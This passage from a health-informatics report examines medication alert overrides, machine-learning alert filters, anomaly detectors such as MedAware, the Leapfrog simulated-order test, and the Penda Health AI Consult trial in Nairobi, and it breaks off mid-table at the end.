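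Recoding probably does not explain all of the fall in antibiotic prescribing. In the pilot, prescribing for all respiratory infections combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, and moving patients between diagnoses would not change that overall rate. In the study of 29 practices, prescribing was lower after the programme than before it in every group of diagnoses, including those that often justify an antibiotic, where rates should have risen if doctors had only moved treated colds into them. Kraemer and colleagues could not test for recoding in the opioid trial.

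### How often to ask

Clinicians can come to enter justifications as automatically as they dismiss alerts, as happened with many of the typed override reasons in Riyadh and at the American veterans' hospitals. A note in the patient's record is more public, but if every chart contains dozens of justifications, colleagues will stop reading them and the notes will no longer put pressure on the clinician.

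Repetition is unlikely to explain the weak result for opioids. Kraemer and colleagues counted 447 guideline alerts among 525 clinicians in about 17 months, an average of less than one each. The true number may be higher, because 703 patients received an opioid. A prompt can therefore fail even when clinicians rarely see it.

The researchers who followed up the BEAGLE trial recommend either leaving such alerts in place or showing them less often to limit alert fatigue. Neither BEAGLE nor the antibiotic trial tested different frequencies, so the best frequency is unknown. Monthly emails avoid most of this problem because a doctor receives 12 a year, however many prescriptions they write.

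## Machine learning that filters alerts and flags unusual prescriptions

Machine learning software finds patterns in past records and can use thousands of facts about a patient, while staff who review alerts by hand can weigh only a few at a time. A hospital could use the software to hide alerts that it predicts clinicians will override, or to flag prescriptions that look unusual for the patient even if no rule covers them.

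Few of these systems have been used in patient care. In *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*, Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found ten studies of AI for hospital medication alerts. Only two described systems in live use, and none of the ten tested its model on data from another institution.

### Predicting overrides

Models that predict overrides are trained on the alert log. Each past alert becomes one training example, which combines facts known before the alert appeared with a label for the clinician's response, usually "accepted" or "not accepted". The facts can include the patient's age, diagnoses and test results, the drug and dose, and the clinician's role.

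In 2022 Siru Liu and others published a test of machine learning models for filtering alerts, using about 3.5 million medication alerts from University of Utah Health. The best model used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the alert, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees estimate the chance that the clinician will accept the alert, and the filter hides any alert whose estimated chance is below a cutoff.

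The team required the filter to keep at least 99% of the alerts that clinicians had accepted, which put the cutoff at 0.06. That number implies a judgement about costs. Let p be the estimated chance of acceptance, M the cost of hiding an alert the clinician would have accepted, and F the cost of showing one the clinician would have overridden. Hiding the alert is worthwhile if:

p × M < (1 − p) × F

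At the cutoff the two sides are equal, so M ÷ F is 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16. If the scores are accurate probabilities, one lost acceptance counts as much as 16 needless alerts. That ratio may be reasonable for a duplicate-drug warning but seems far too low for a tenfold overdose, so a hospital might want different cutoffs for different types of alert.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* that the filter hid 294,871 alerts (54.1%) in the test records and lost 430 that clinicians had accepted (0.9% of accepted alerts). It hid almost 700 alerts for each accepted one it lost. The other kinds of model they tried hid between 14% and 39% of alerts under the same 99% requirement.

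### Learning from mistaken dismissals

The 430 lost alerts include only those that clinicians accepted. A correct alert that a tired doctor overrode has the same label as a useless one, so the filter can hide it without the loss being counted.

Suppose a hospital displays 10,000 alerts, of which 1,000 are valid, and clinicians accept half of the valid alerts and override all the others. A filter then hides 54% of all alerts and 1% of the accepted ones. If the filter cannot distinguish the valid alerts that clinicians overrode from the invalid ones, it hides the same share of both.

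| Alerts | Number | Hidden by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and accepted | 500 | 5 |
| Valid but overridden | 500 | 284 |
| Invalid and overridden | 9,000 | 5,111 |

The developers would report that the filter hid 1% of accepted alerts, although it hid 29% of valid ones. That share would be smaller if the valid alerts clinicians dismissed resembled the ones they accepted, and larger if clinicians routinely dismissed a whole type of valid alert. The developers cannot tell from the log which is the case.

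The reviewed alerts from the Seoul emergency department show how unreliable these labels can be. Physicians there overrode more than half of the relevant alerts, so a model trained on their responses would learn to hide relevant alerts too. The "accepted" label would also be unreliable, because 14 of the 27 alerts they did not override were irrelevant. Park and colleagues suggest that habit explains some of the wrong responses. Masud and colleagues warn that models based on users' responses may perpetuate poor decisions.

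Hiding an alert could do harm even if the doctor would have ignored it, because it removes the chance that another doctor might heed it, or that the same doctor might do so once there were fewer false alerts.

### A filter in live use

Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, tested override prediction in live care at NYU Langone Health in New York. They applied it to a passive shingles vaccination reminder that led to a vaccine order only about 5% of the time. Each day the software scored the next day's appointments and hid the reminder for those below a cutoff, which the team had set to remove about half of the reminders.

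For six weeks, the researchers turned the filter on and off in alternate weeks. The filter reduced the average number of reminders from 6,124 a week to 3,541, while vaccine orders averaged 331 a week without it and 326 with it. The difference in orders could easily be due to chance, but three weeks with the filter and three without are too few to rule out a 10% drop in orders.

The clinician's past responses influenced the score most. Some clinicians never responded to the reminder and others responded 92% of the time, so the filter was most likely to hide it from those who ignored it. Whether a clinician saw a reminder therefore depended partly on their habits, not just on the patient's need for the vaccine. Chen and colleagues also could not measure how clinicians would have responded to the hidden reminders.

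A shingles reminder is a fairly safe alert to try filtering, because a patient who misses the vaccine at one visit can usually get it at the next. The result is only weak evidence about whether warnings of dangerous prescriptions can be hidden safely.

### Expert labels and readable rules

Developers can avoid training models on careless clicks by having experts label the alerts, but this is slow. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a 2026 review, lists one model trained and tested on 3,047 expert-labelled samples, less than a thousandth of the number of alerts in the Utah study. That model missed 20% of the cases it was meant to find.

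Experts also need to agree on what makes an alert worth showing. For *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026), pharmacists from several hospitals trained together, and then two of them judged each alert. They counted an alert as relevant if it warranted a pharmacist's check, even if only to rule out an exception. This standard is more lenient than the one the Erlangen pharmacists used.

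Another remedy is to use the model to suggest changes to the rules and let people decide whether to make them. Liu and colleagues trained a model on almost three million alerts at Vanderbilt, then used explanation software to turn the patterns it had learned into statements such as "if the patient is in a hospice, clinicians are unlikely to accept the breast screening alert". They treated each statement as a suggestion to stop the alert in those circumstances.

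The software produced 1,727 suggestions that met the team's statistical criteria. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that staff had made on their own, and clinicians judged another 20 correct. One suggestion was to stop showing pregnancy warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients on the postpartum ward, who had already given birth.

The 96 helpful suggestions would have removed 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. About 92% of that reduction came from two alerts, one asking staff to confirm that a patient had arrived in bed and one about unfinished medication lists. The 278,807 alerts also include nearly 9,000 reminders to offer naloxone, an overdose antidote, which the hospital decided to keep because of a Tennessee law.

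The rejected suggestions show the label problem most clearly. One would have stopped an alert about suicidal patients for clinicians logged in under a behavioural health department, because they seldom accepted it. The experts replied that the department did not affect whether the alert was appropriate and that the staff might need training. Another would have stopped reminders to weigh children at a hospital that mainly treated adults, though low acceptance there may also have meant that staff were neglecting the task. An automatic filter could have hidden both alerts without anyone asking why staff ignored them.

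Liu and colleagues tested the suggestions only on past records, so the effect on patients is unknown.

### Overrides as training data for clinical AI

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes using overrides to improve an AI system's recommendations, not just to decide which to hide. The researchers work for Altitude, a company that has deployed such a system. They base their proposal on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models in which people compare two answers and a "reward model" learns to score answers as those people would. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and does something else has made a similar comparison between two options.

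In the proposal, the chance that a doctor prefers action a′ to recommendation r is:

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

R is the value of an action for this patient under the clinic's payment contract, and σ converts any number into a probability. The factor β is larger for doctors with more skill in the relevant field, so their choices count for more in training.

The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 70 of 100 clinicians reject advice to start a heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, and the 30 experienced ones accept it. If every response counts equally, the rejections train the system to treat the advice as bad. In a simple weighted vote, each experienced clinician's response would need more than about 2.3 times the weight of each other response to reverse that result.

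Skill is hard to measure. The proposal estimates it partly from how well the reward model predicts a clinician's choices, so a doctor who correctly disagrees with a mistaken model could be rated unskilled and have their choices discounted. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and would check the model against patients' outcomes. That check is more practical for blood pressure treatment, which doctors can follow for months, than for medication alerts, because definite injuries after an override are rare.

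They also describe a "no-self-correction problem", in which a system that wrongly stops giving a piece of advice gets no more responses that could correct the mistake. Occasionally showing low-rated advice would help. A hospital with an alert filter could do this by displaying a random one in 20 of the alerts it would otherwise hide. On the Utah figures, clinicians would see about 14,700 extra alerts and accept about 20. Someone would still have to read charts to find the valid alerts that clinicians dismissed.

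The proposal contains no results, and its override percentages are illustrations.

### Flagging unusual prescriptions

Anomaly detection software learns what clinicians usually do for similar patients and flags decisions that differ. It does not need an existing alert or a record of how anyone responded to one. It could therefore catch errors that nobody has written a rule for, such as a drug ordered for the wrong patient.

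Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, give a simple version of the calculation:

Anomaly score = 1 − P(action | patient's condition)

If doctors continue a drug for 97% of similar patients, stopping it has a probability of 3% and a score of 0.97. The system scored each action against the patient's condition on two successive days and used the lower score, so an action triggered an alert only if it was unusual on both days.

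The researchers trained the models on heart surgery patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on patients from the next two years. Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 of the resulting alerts, with three doctors per alert. An alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

The share of true alerts rose from 25% for the weakest anomalies to 66% for the strongest. But 70 of the 99 strongest alerts were about missing laboratory tests. Of the 29 about drugs, 15 (52%) were true. The researchers oversampled high-scoring alerts, so the overall rate of 55% would probably be lower in practice. Pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether alerts were useful (kappa 0.18 to 0.60).

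One useful alert concerned a patient whose thyroid medicine had run out after a week because nobody renewed the order when the hospital stay grew longer. A false alert recommended heparin, a blood thinner, for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written notes, which the software did not use.

Because this method treats common practice as the standard, it would flag a dose of 38½ antibiotic tablets but miss an error that most doctors make. It might also flag a correct treatment for a rare disease. Even unusual orders can escape detection. Graafsma and colleagues report that a model at a Canadian mother-and-child hospital found only 26% of atypical orders, and that 35% of the orders it flagged were truly atypical.

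### MedAware in Boston and Israel

MedAware, a commercial system from an Israeli company, has the most clinical evidence of any anomaly detector. Gordon Schiff and others (2017) tested it on outpatient and inpatient records from two Boston medical centres and judged 96 of the 126 alerts they reviewed (76%) clinically valid. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports that three-quarters of the valid alerts, or 57% of all those reviewed, were clinically useful. A later Boston study, described in *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), found that the hospitals' existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts.

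Segal and others (2019) tested the system in live care in an internal medicine department at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, after running it in shadow mode for several months. The table compares it with the hospital's older rule-based system. The last two rows are estimates, calculated by applying the published percentages to the older system's roughly 28,900 alerts (37.1% of 78,017 medication orders) and to MedAware's 282.

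| | Older system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts as a share of orders | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| Alerts judged clinically relevant | 16% | 85% |
| Alerts that changed practice | 5.3% | 43% |
| Relevant alerts, estimated | 4,600 | 240 |
| Changes in practice, estimated | 1,500 | 120 |

*Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* gives slightly different results for MedAware, with 135 prescriptions stopped or changed after 282 alerts (48%).

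Each MedAware alert was far more likely to be useful, but the older system's alerts apparently led to about 12 times as many prescribing changes in total, assuming that both sets of rates apply to the same orders. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* says that MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes, but this is true only per alert. A hospital that replaced its old system with MedAware would spare its doctors tens of thousands of interruptions but could lose most of the useful warnings.

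The two systems also look for different things. About 60% of MedAware's alerts came after the doctor had prescribed the drug, when something in the patient's record changed. The older system didn't monitor for such changes. This difference is a reason to use MedAware alongside a smaller set of well-chosen rules.

The study did not randomly assign patients or show that MedAware prevented injuries. Its report also left out how the software learns, so other researchers cannot reproduce the method. The omission was probably for commercial reasons, according to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*.

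The other live system in Graafsma and colleagues' review combined a neural network with rules for selected medicines in children's outpatient clinics at a Korean university hospital. Alerts fell from 1,613 to 158 a month, and 73% of the prescriptions the model flagged were errors. The model detected 81% of prescription errors, so the reduction in alerts came with a risk of missing about one in five.

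### Language models as filters

A language model can read written notes, so it might have noticed that the heart surgery patient was bleeding. Researchers have mostly tried such models in more limited roles. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), the Vanderbilt team asked ChatGPT how to improve existing alert rules. Vanderbilt Health's *Chatbot weighs in for clinical decision support* (2024) reports that ChatGPT could consider an alert more broadly than a reviewer from one specialty, but that it invented a drug name. A pharmacist can easily reject a suggestion that contains a fictitious drug, but if a model made a similar mistake while filtering alerts, the warning would disappear, leaving nothing for anyone to check.

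Masud and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that studies of language models for improving alerts had not used patients' own data to decide which alerts to suppress. An Italian prototype does search clinical notes for signs that a patient has tolerated a drug, but its developers tested it on stored and synthetic cases, not in live care.

Tests of how well language models recognise drug interactions give some idea of how well they would filter alerts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established software identified 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4, a model from 2023, identified 80. In a more recent comparison on oral surgery cases, DeepSeek-Chat raised no false warnings but missed 82% of the interactions that called for action. ChatGPT-5 caught 98% of those interactions and cleared 57% of the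 harmless combinations.

If ChatGPT-5 performed equally well as a filter, it would remove about as many needless alerts as the Utah model, along with 2% of the important ones. That 2% would be more meaningful than the Utah model's 0.9%, because experts decided which interactions mattered, rather than the clinicians who had dismissed the alerts. But oral surgery involves a narrow range of drugs, and a hospital would need to repeat the test on its own patients before letting the model hide alerts.

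## Testing order-entry systems with simulated prescriptions

A hospital can enter dangerous prescriptions for fictitious patients to find out which ones its software lets through without a warning. Override logs do not show such failures because they record only the alerts that fired. In 2024, nearly 3,000 hospitals in the United States ran a simulated test from the Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that publishes hospital safety ratings.

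### How the test works

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital and the University of Utah designed the test, which has been part of Leapfrog's annual hospital survey since 2008. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A hospital receives the details of 10 to 14 fictitious patients, including ages, weights, allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them in its working record system. A licensed prescriber then enters a list of test orders and notes any warning, advice or block that appears. Staff copy these notes into an online form and get a score immediately.

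Leapfrog Group's *2026 Leapfrog Hospital Survey* (2026) includes an example order for the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a patient with severe kidney failure. The hospital gets credit if the software warns about the patient's kidneys and no credit if the order goes through without a warning. Almost all the dangerous orders in the test come from real cases in which patients were injured or died, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020). Hospitals have six hours to finish the test, and most take two or three.

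The score is the number of correct responses divided by the number of test orders the hospital was able to enter, so drugs it doesn't stock don't count against it. To meet Leapfrog's standard, a hospital must respond correctly to at least 60% of the orders. Prescribers must also enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer.

The test includes ordinary control orders that should not produce a warning. If a hospital reports warnings for too many of these, Leapfrog assumes the hospital's answers may be inaccurate, publishes its result as "Incomplete Evaluation" and makes it wait 120 days before retaking the test. Fewer than 1% of hospitals a year are disqualified for this or for running out of time.

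### Results since 2008

*Mixed Results In The Safety Performance Of Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Metzger, Welebob and colleagues, 2010) reported the first results, from 62 hospitals that volunteered for the test in 2008. The hospitals' systems detected only 53% of the simulated orders that would have killed a patient, and between 10% and 82% of those that would have caused other serious injuries.

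Classen and colleagues followed the scores for the next decade. The average rose from 53.9% in 2009, when 157 hospitals took the test, to 65.6% in 2018, when 1,812 did. The true national average was probably lower, because the researchers kept the better score if a hospital took the test twice in a year, and hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety than others.

Hospitals also caught more of the potentially fatal orders, 83% in 2018 compared with 75.7% a year earlier, according to *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records* (Bates, Newark and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had expected a figure close to 100%. A hospital can miss some of these orders and still meet the standard, because the overall score has no separate pass mark for them. Leapfrog lists the missed orders on the hospital's results page.

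Hospitals' current performance is harder to determine. Co and colleagues put recent overall scores at about 75%, but the studies they cite for that figure appeared in 2020 or earlier. They also report 2024 test scores for two health systems, which ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals in one system and from 26% to 89% among the 16 in the other.

Scores from the current Leapfrog test are not directly comparable with those from 2018. Leapfrog has dropped allergy orders, which nearly every hospital caught, and the overall score now counts harmless orders, which it previously excluded.

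### What hospitals catch and what they miss

The table shows the share of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block. The first column of results comes from *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023), which studied 112 hospitals. The other two come from Co and colleagues, who compared hospitals that used Medi-Span, a commercial drug knowledge base, to Medi-Span running outside any hospital with every alert switched on.

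| Danger in the test order | 112 hospitals, 2017–2018 | Medi-Span hospitals, 2018 | Medi-Span with every alert on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong route | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| Single dose too high | 88% | 81% | 100% |
| Daily dose too high | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| Drug interaction | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| Laboratory result | 52% | Left out | Left out |
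| Drug level or blood test needed | 33% | Left out | Left out |
| Patient's diagnosis | 32% | 36% | 100% |
| Patient's age | 31% | 22% | 100% |

Hospitals score well on checks that need only the order itself or a list of the patient's allergies or other drugs. They score worse on checks that need the patient's diagnosis or test results. Some of these checks are hard to run because the record is incomplete. For example, Co and colleagues say that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, so warnings about drugs that harm a fetus often fail to appear.

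The results for age are poor apparently because most hospitals have switched the age warnings off or never switched them on. Missing data cannot explain these results, because every record contains the patient's age and Medi-Span caught all of these orders.

Hospitals may be leaving out the wrong alerts. If the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues is typical, hospitals have nearly complete coverage for allergy alerts, which doctors are usually right to dismiss, but poor coverage for age alerts, which they are usually wrong to dismiss.

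Hospitals did better than the knowledge base only on wrong-route orders. They can prevent these errors without an alert by removing the dangerous option from the ordering menu. Some offer the cancer drug vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, because it can kill if injected into the spinal fluid.

### The same software with different scores

Medi-Span scored 94% overall with every alert on, but the 358 hospitals that used it had yearly average scores of between 61% and 69% from 2017 to 2019. Co and colleagues conclude that a hospital's settings matter far more than which company supplied its record system. Two of the five researchers worked for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and benefits if hospitals' settings are blamed for missed orders.

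Other evidence supports their conclusion, though. Bates and colleagues looked at hospitals that had the same record system and drug database. Scores still ranged from 29% to 94% for the most consistent combination and from 14% to 100% for the least consistent.

The record system's supplier makes some difference. Classen and colleagues found that average scores ranged from 53.4% to 67.4% across suppliers, and that the choice of supplier explained 9.9% of the variation between hospitals. Co and colleagues found that it explained only 0.1%, but 77% of their hospitals used the same supplier, which limited how much of the variation it could explain.

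Some of the spread between hospitals may be noise, because each hospital gets a slightly different random selection of orders. If a hospital's software would catch 65% of all possible orders, its score on 40 of them chosen at random could be 15 points higher or lower. Staff may also differ in how carefully they enter the patients and note the warnings. Neither seems enough to explain a gap of 63 points between hospitals in one health system.

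### Whether a higher score means fewer injuries

The main evidence linking the score to patient harm is a 2013 study by Leung and others. They reviewed 1,000 adult admissions at five community hospitals and compared the rate of preventable adverse drug events with each hospital's score. For every five-point increase in the score, the rate was 43% lower (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%).

This effect is too large to take literally. If it held across the scale, a 20-point increase would eliminate about 89% of preventable injuries, even though many are unrelated to the alerts in the test. The study had 1,000 patients but only five hospital scores, so one unusual hospital could have changed the result. Hospitals that set up their software carefully may also be more careful in other ways. Alerts should also prevent errors that happen not to injure anyone, but when the researchers added these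 potential adverse drug events to the count, they found no significant relationship with the score.

Bates and colleagues also say that better scores are associated with lower hospital mortality. But the study they cite was published in mid-2008, when the first hospitals were still taking the test, so it is very unlikely to have used those hospitals' scores.

### Harmless orders

A hospital could catch more dangerous orders by switching on every alert it has. To discourage this, the test includes "nuisance" orders, which are drug combinations that some databases flag but that pose little danger. One example is the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide with captopril, another blood pressure drug. The correct response to these orders is no warning. (The control orders have a different purpose, which is to detect false reporting.)

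Hospitals handled 65.7% of the nuisance orders correctly in 2014 and 89.7% in 2018. Bates and colleagues found that hospitals that warned about more than one nuisance order scored 3.19 percentage points higher overall, and they suggest that some hospitals get high scores by warning too much. Zoe Co led the team's 2020 article on this trade-off, *The tradeoffs between safety and alert fatigue*.

The trade-off looks modest. On a test with 50 scored orders, 3.19 points is fewer than two extra catches. Clinicians do not seem to dislike the software more at high-scoring hospitals either. Classen and colleagues surveyed 5,689 of them and found that a rating one point better on a five-point scale went with a score 1.1 percentage points higher. (The paper describes 1 as the best rating, which would reverse this result, but it interprets higher ratings as better.)

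However, nuisance orders test for only one kind of excess alert, a warning about a combination that is harmless for nearly everyone. Many irrelevant alerts, including most of those in the Erlangen study, concern dangers that are real for some patients but not for the one being treated. A hospital's system could show no alerts for the nuisance orders in the test and still often interrupt doctors with this second kind.

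Nuisance orders now count towards the overall score, so a hospital gets credit when its system doesn't warn about them. Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) says that a hospital must show that its system can warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, but this credit means a hospital can pass with a slightly lower rate. Suppose a test has 40 dangerous orders and five nuisance orders. A hospital whose system warns about 22 of the dangerous orders (55%) and none of the nuisance orders has 27 correct responses out of 45, which is 60%.

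### Alerts that count even if doctors ignore them

The test measures whether a warning appears, not whether a doctor would act on it. In the 2013 overdose at UCSF, the software warned both the doctor and the pharmacist, so the test would have counted a simulated order for the same dose as caught.

A hospital with a higher score could therefore stop fewer dangerous orders. The table compares two hypothetical hospitals, using the rates at which clinicians acted on true alerts in the earlier signal detection example.

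| | Selective hospital | Hospital with every alert on |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders that produce an alert | 65% | 94% |
| Share of all alerts that are true | 10% | 2% |
| True alerts that clinicians act on | 79% | 38% |
| Dangerous orders stopped | 51% | 36% |

Co and colleagues think that hospitals need to turn on more types of alert, but that clinicians will tolerate this only if suppliers make the alerts more specific. Their Medi-Span comparison does not include a score for nuisance orders. A product with every alert turned on would presumably score badly on those orders.

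The score does not distinguish between alerts and hard stops, but Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends hard stops only for the few orders that are never justified, such as vincristine injected into the spinal fluid. For warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the combination in the Philadelphia trial, it recommends an alert but not a hard stop.

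### Preparing for the test

Hospitals take the Leapfrog test without an outside observer and know what kinds of order to expect. Leapfrog's guidance gives dozens of examples of dangerous combinations, and a sample test includes one order from each category. Random selection of the orders makes the answers hard to memorise, but a hospital can still switch on the alerts that Leapfrog mentions without changing the others.

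Leapfrog Group (2010) reports that nearly all of the first 214 hospitals improved their scores when they adjusted their systems and repeated the test. Publicity also seems to help. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, a regression discontinuity study of 1,183 hospitals, found that those given negative public feedback on their 2017 results improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the next year (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 16.8).

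These gains benefit patients who would otherwise have received a drug or dose that the hospital now warns about. But if hospitals concentrate on orders that are likely to be in the test, their scores will overstate how well they catch other dangerous orders. The fictitious patients also have complete diagnoses and laboratory results, whereas a real patient's asthma or pregnancy may be missing from the record.

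A good score can also go out of date, because a later software update may break a rule. The amiodarone alert at Brigham and Women's failed unnoticed for more than three years. A test using a fictitious patient who had taken amiodarone for a year without a thyroid test would have exposed the fault as soon as someone entered the drug under its new code. Classen and colleagues recommend testing at least once a year or after each upgrade. Co and colleagues want hospitals to test AI tools for medication orders at least as often, because small changes in a hospital's data can alter how these tools perform even when the software stays the same.

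## Reviewing the advice of large language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can read a clinician's notes and comment on almost anything in them, from a missing blood pressure to a doubtful diagnosis, whereas a drug interaction rule can warn only about the pairs of drugs on its list. The best-studied system that uses such a model to review clinicians' work is AI Consult. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, built it on a model from OpenAI. Most of its advice was sound, but at first even its most serious warnings had very little effect on what clinicians did.

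### Green, yellow and red

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then handle nearly every kind of complaint without a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda tried to support these clinicians. Penda first used fixed rules for some common conditions. In February 2024 it added a button for requesting comments from a language model, which clinicians used in about 60% of visits.

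In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The model's advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found a harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, the advice removed a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes.

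Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the auditors' standards, a sample of that size would have contained no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably applied different standards, unless the tool had changed between the two reviews.

In January 2025 Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. When a clinician leaves an important field after typing in it, the software sends the notes to the model without the patient's name. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, a passive alert that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, a soft stop that the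 clinician must view and acknowledge.

Penda set the thresholds for each colour by rewriting the model's instructions and the examples in them, rather than by using a severity table. Staff added examples so that missing vital signs would produce a red alert. They relaxed the standard for incomplete patient histories, because clinicians would have had to change how they worked to meet it. Testing also showed that acknowledging one red alert triggered another check, which could produce another red alert. Clinicians also needed the green check mark, because without it they waited in case a warning was coming.

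The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

### The "left in red" rate

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them. Penda then compared the groups by "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final comment on any part of the visit was still red.

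At the start, the rate was between 35% and 40% in both groups. Clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer problems uncorrected than those who didn't. This would not have been visible in a log of clicks, because clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert whether or not they acted on it.

Penda's reviewers found that the red alerts were generally of high quality. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians often ignored them because they did not know how important the alerts were. Some also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, arranged for respected colleagues to coach the others, and discussed real cases in which an alert had helped. It also told each clinician how often they ignored red alerts and which tenth of the group they were in. Similar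 peer comparison had reduced antibiotic prescribing in the United States.

The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda made all these changes within a few weeks, so how much the ranking contributed is unknown. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rate rose again towards the end.

A clinician could in principle lower the rate by writing whatever the model would rate well. To find out whether the colours reflected the quality of care, 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each clinician was in.

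| Part of the visit | Errors when the final colour was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours tracked quality, except for the choice of tests. But the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the cases with a green check mark, so a clinician who took green to mean that there was no error would often have been wrong. They also found no treatment error in about a third of the cases left in red, and in some of those the clinician may have been right to ignore the alert.

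Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors during the main study period. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and chance could explain both. This suggests that the tool helped only once clinicians acted on it, though more reliable software may also have contributed to the improvement.

The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the ratings without improving care to the same extent. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When staff phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

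### The randomised trial

A formal trial followed almost immediately, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

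Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted estimate as "a 23% decrease in treatment failures".

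The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

An expert panel again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult, with about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure and malnutrition, perhaps because few patients had each condition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents.

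Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the benefit. It started four days after the earlier study ended, at the same clinics. About half of the clinicians in that study had been using AI Consult for 11 weeks, and some of them were probably in the trial's control group. During those weeks, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check had fallen from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so these clinicians may have kept good habits after losing the tool. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to use the advice, although pressure from managers and colleagues seems to have made a large difference in the earlier study.

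The trial used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026. Newer models should give better advice, so the trial's figures for advice quality are out of date. A better model alone would not get clinicians to act on advice they already ignore.

### A thousand red alerts

The trial's panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. For each one, they judged the advice, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's decision was justified.

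| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Yes or mostly 918, neutral 40, no or somewhat not 42 |
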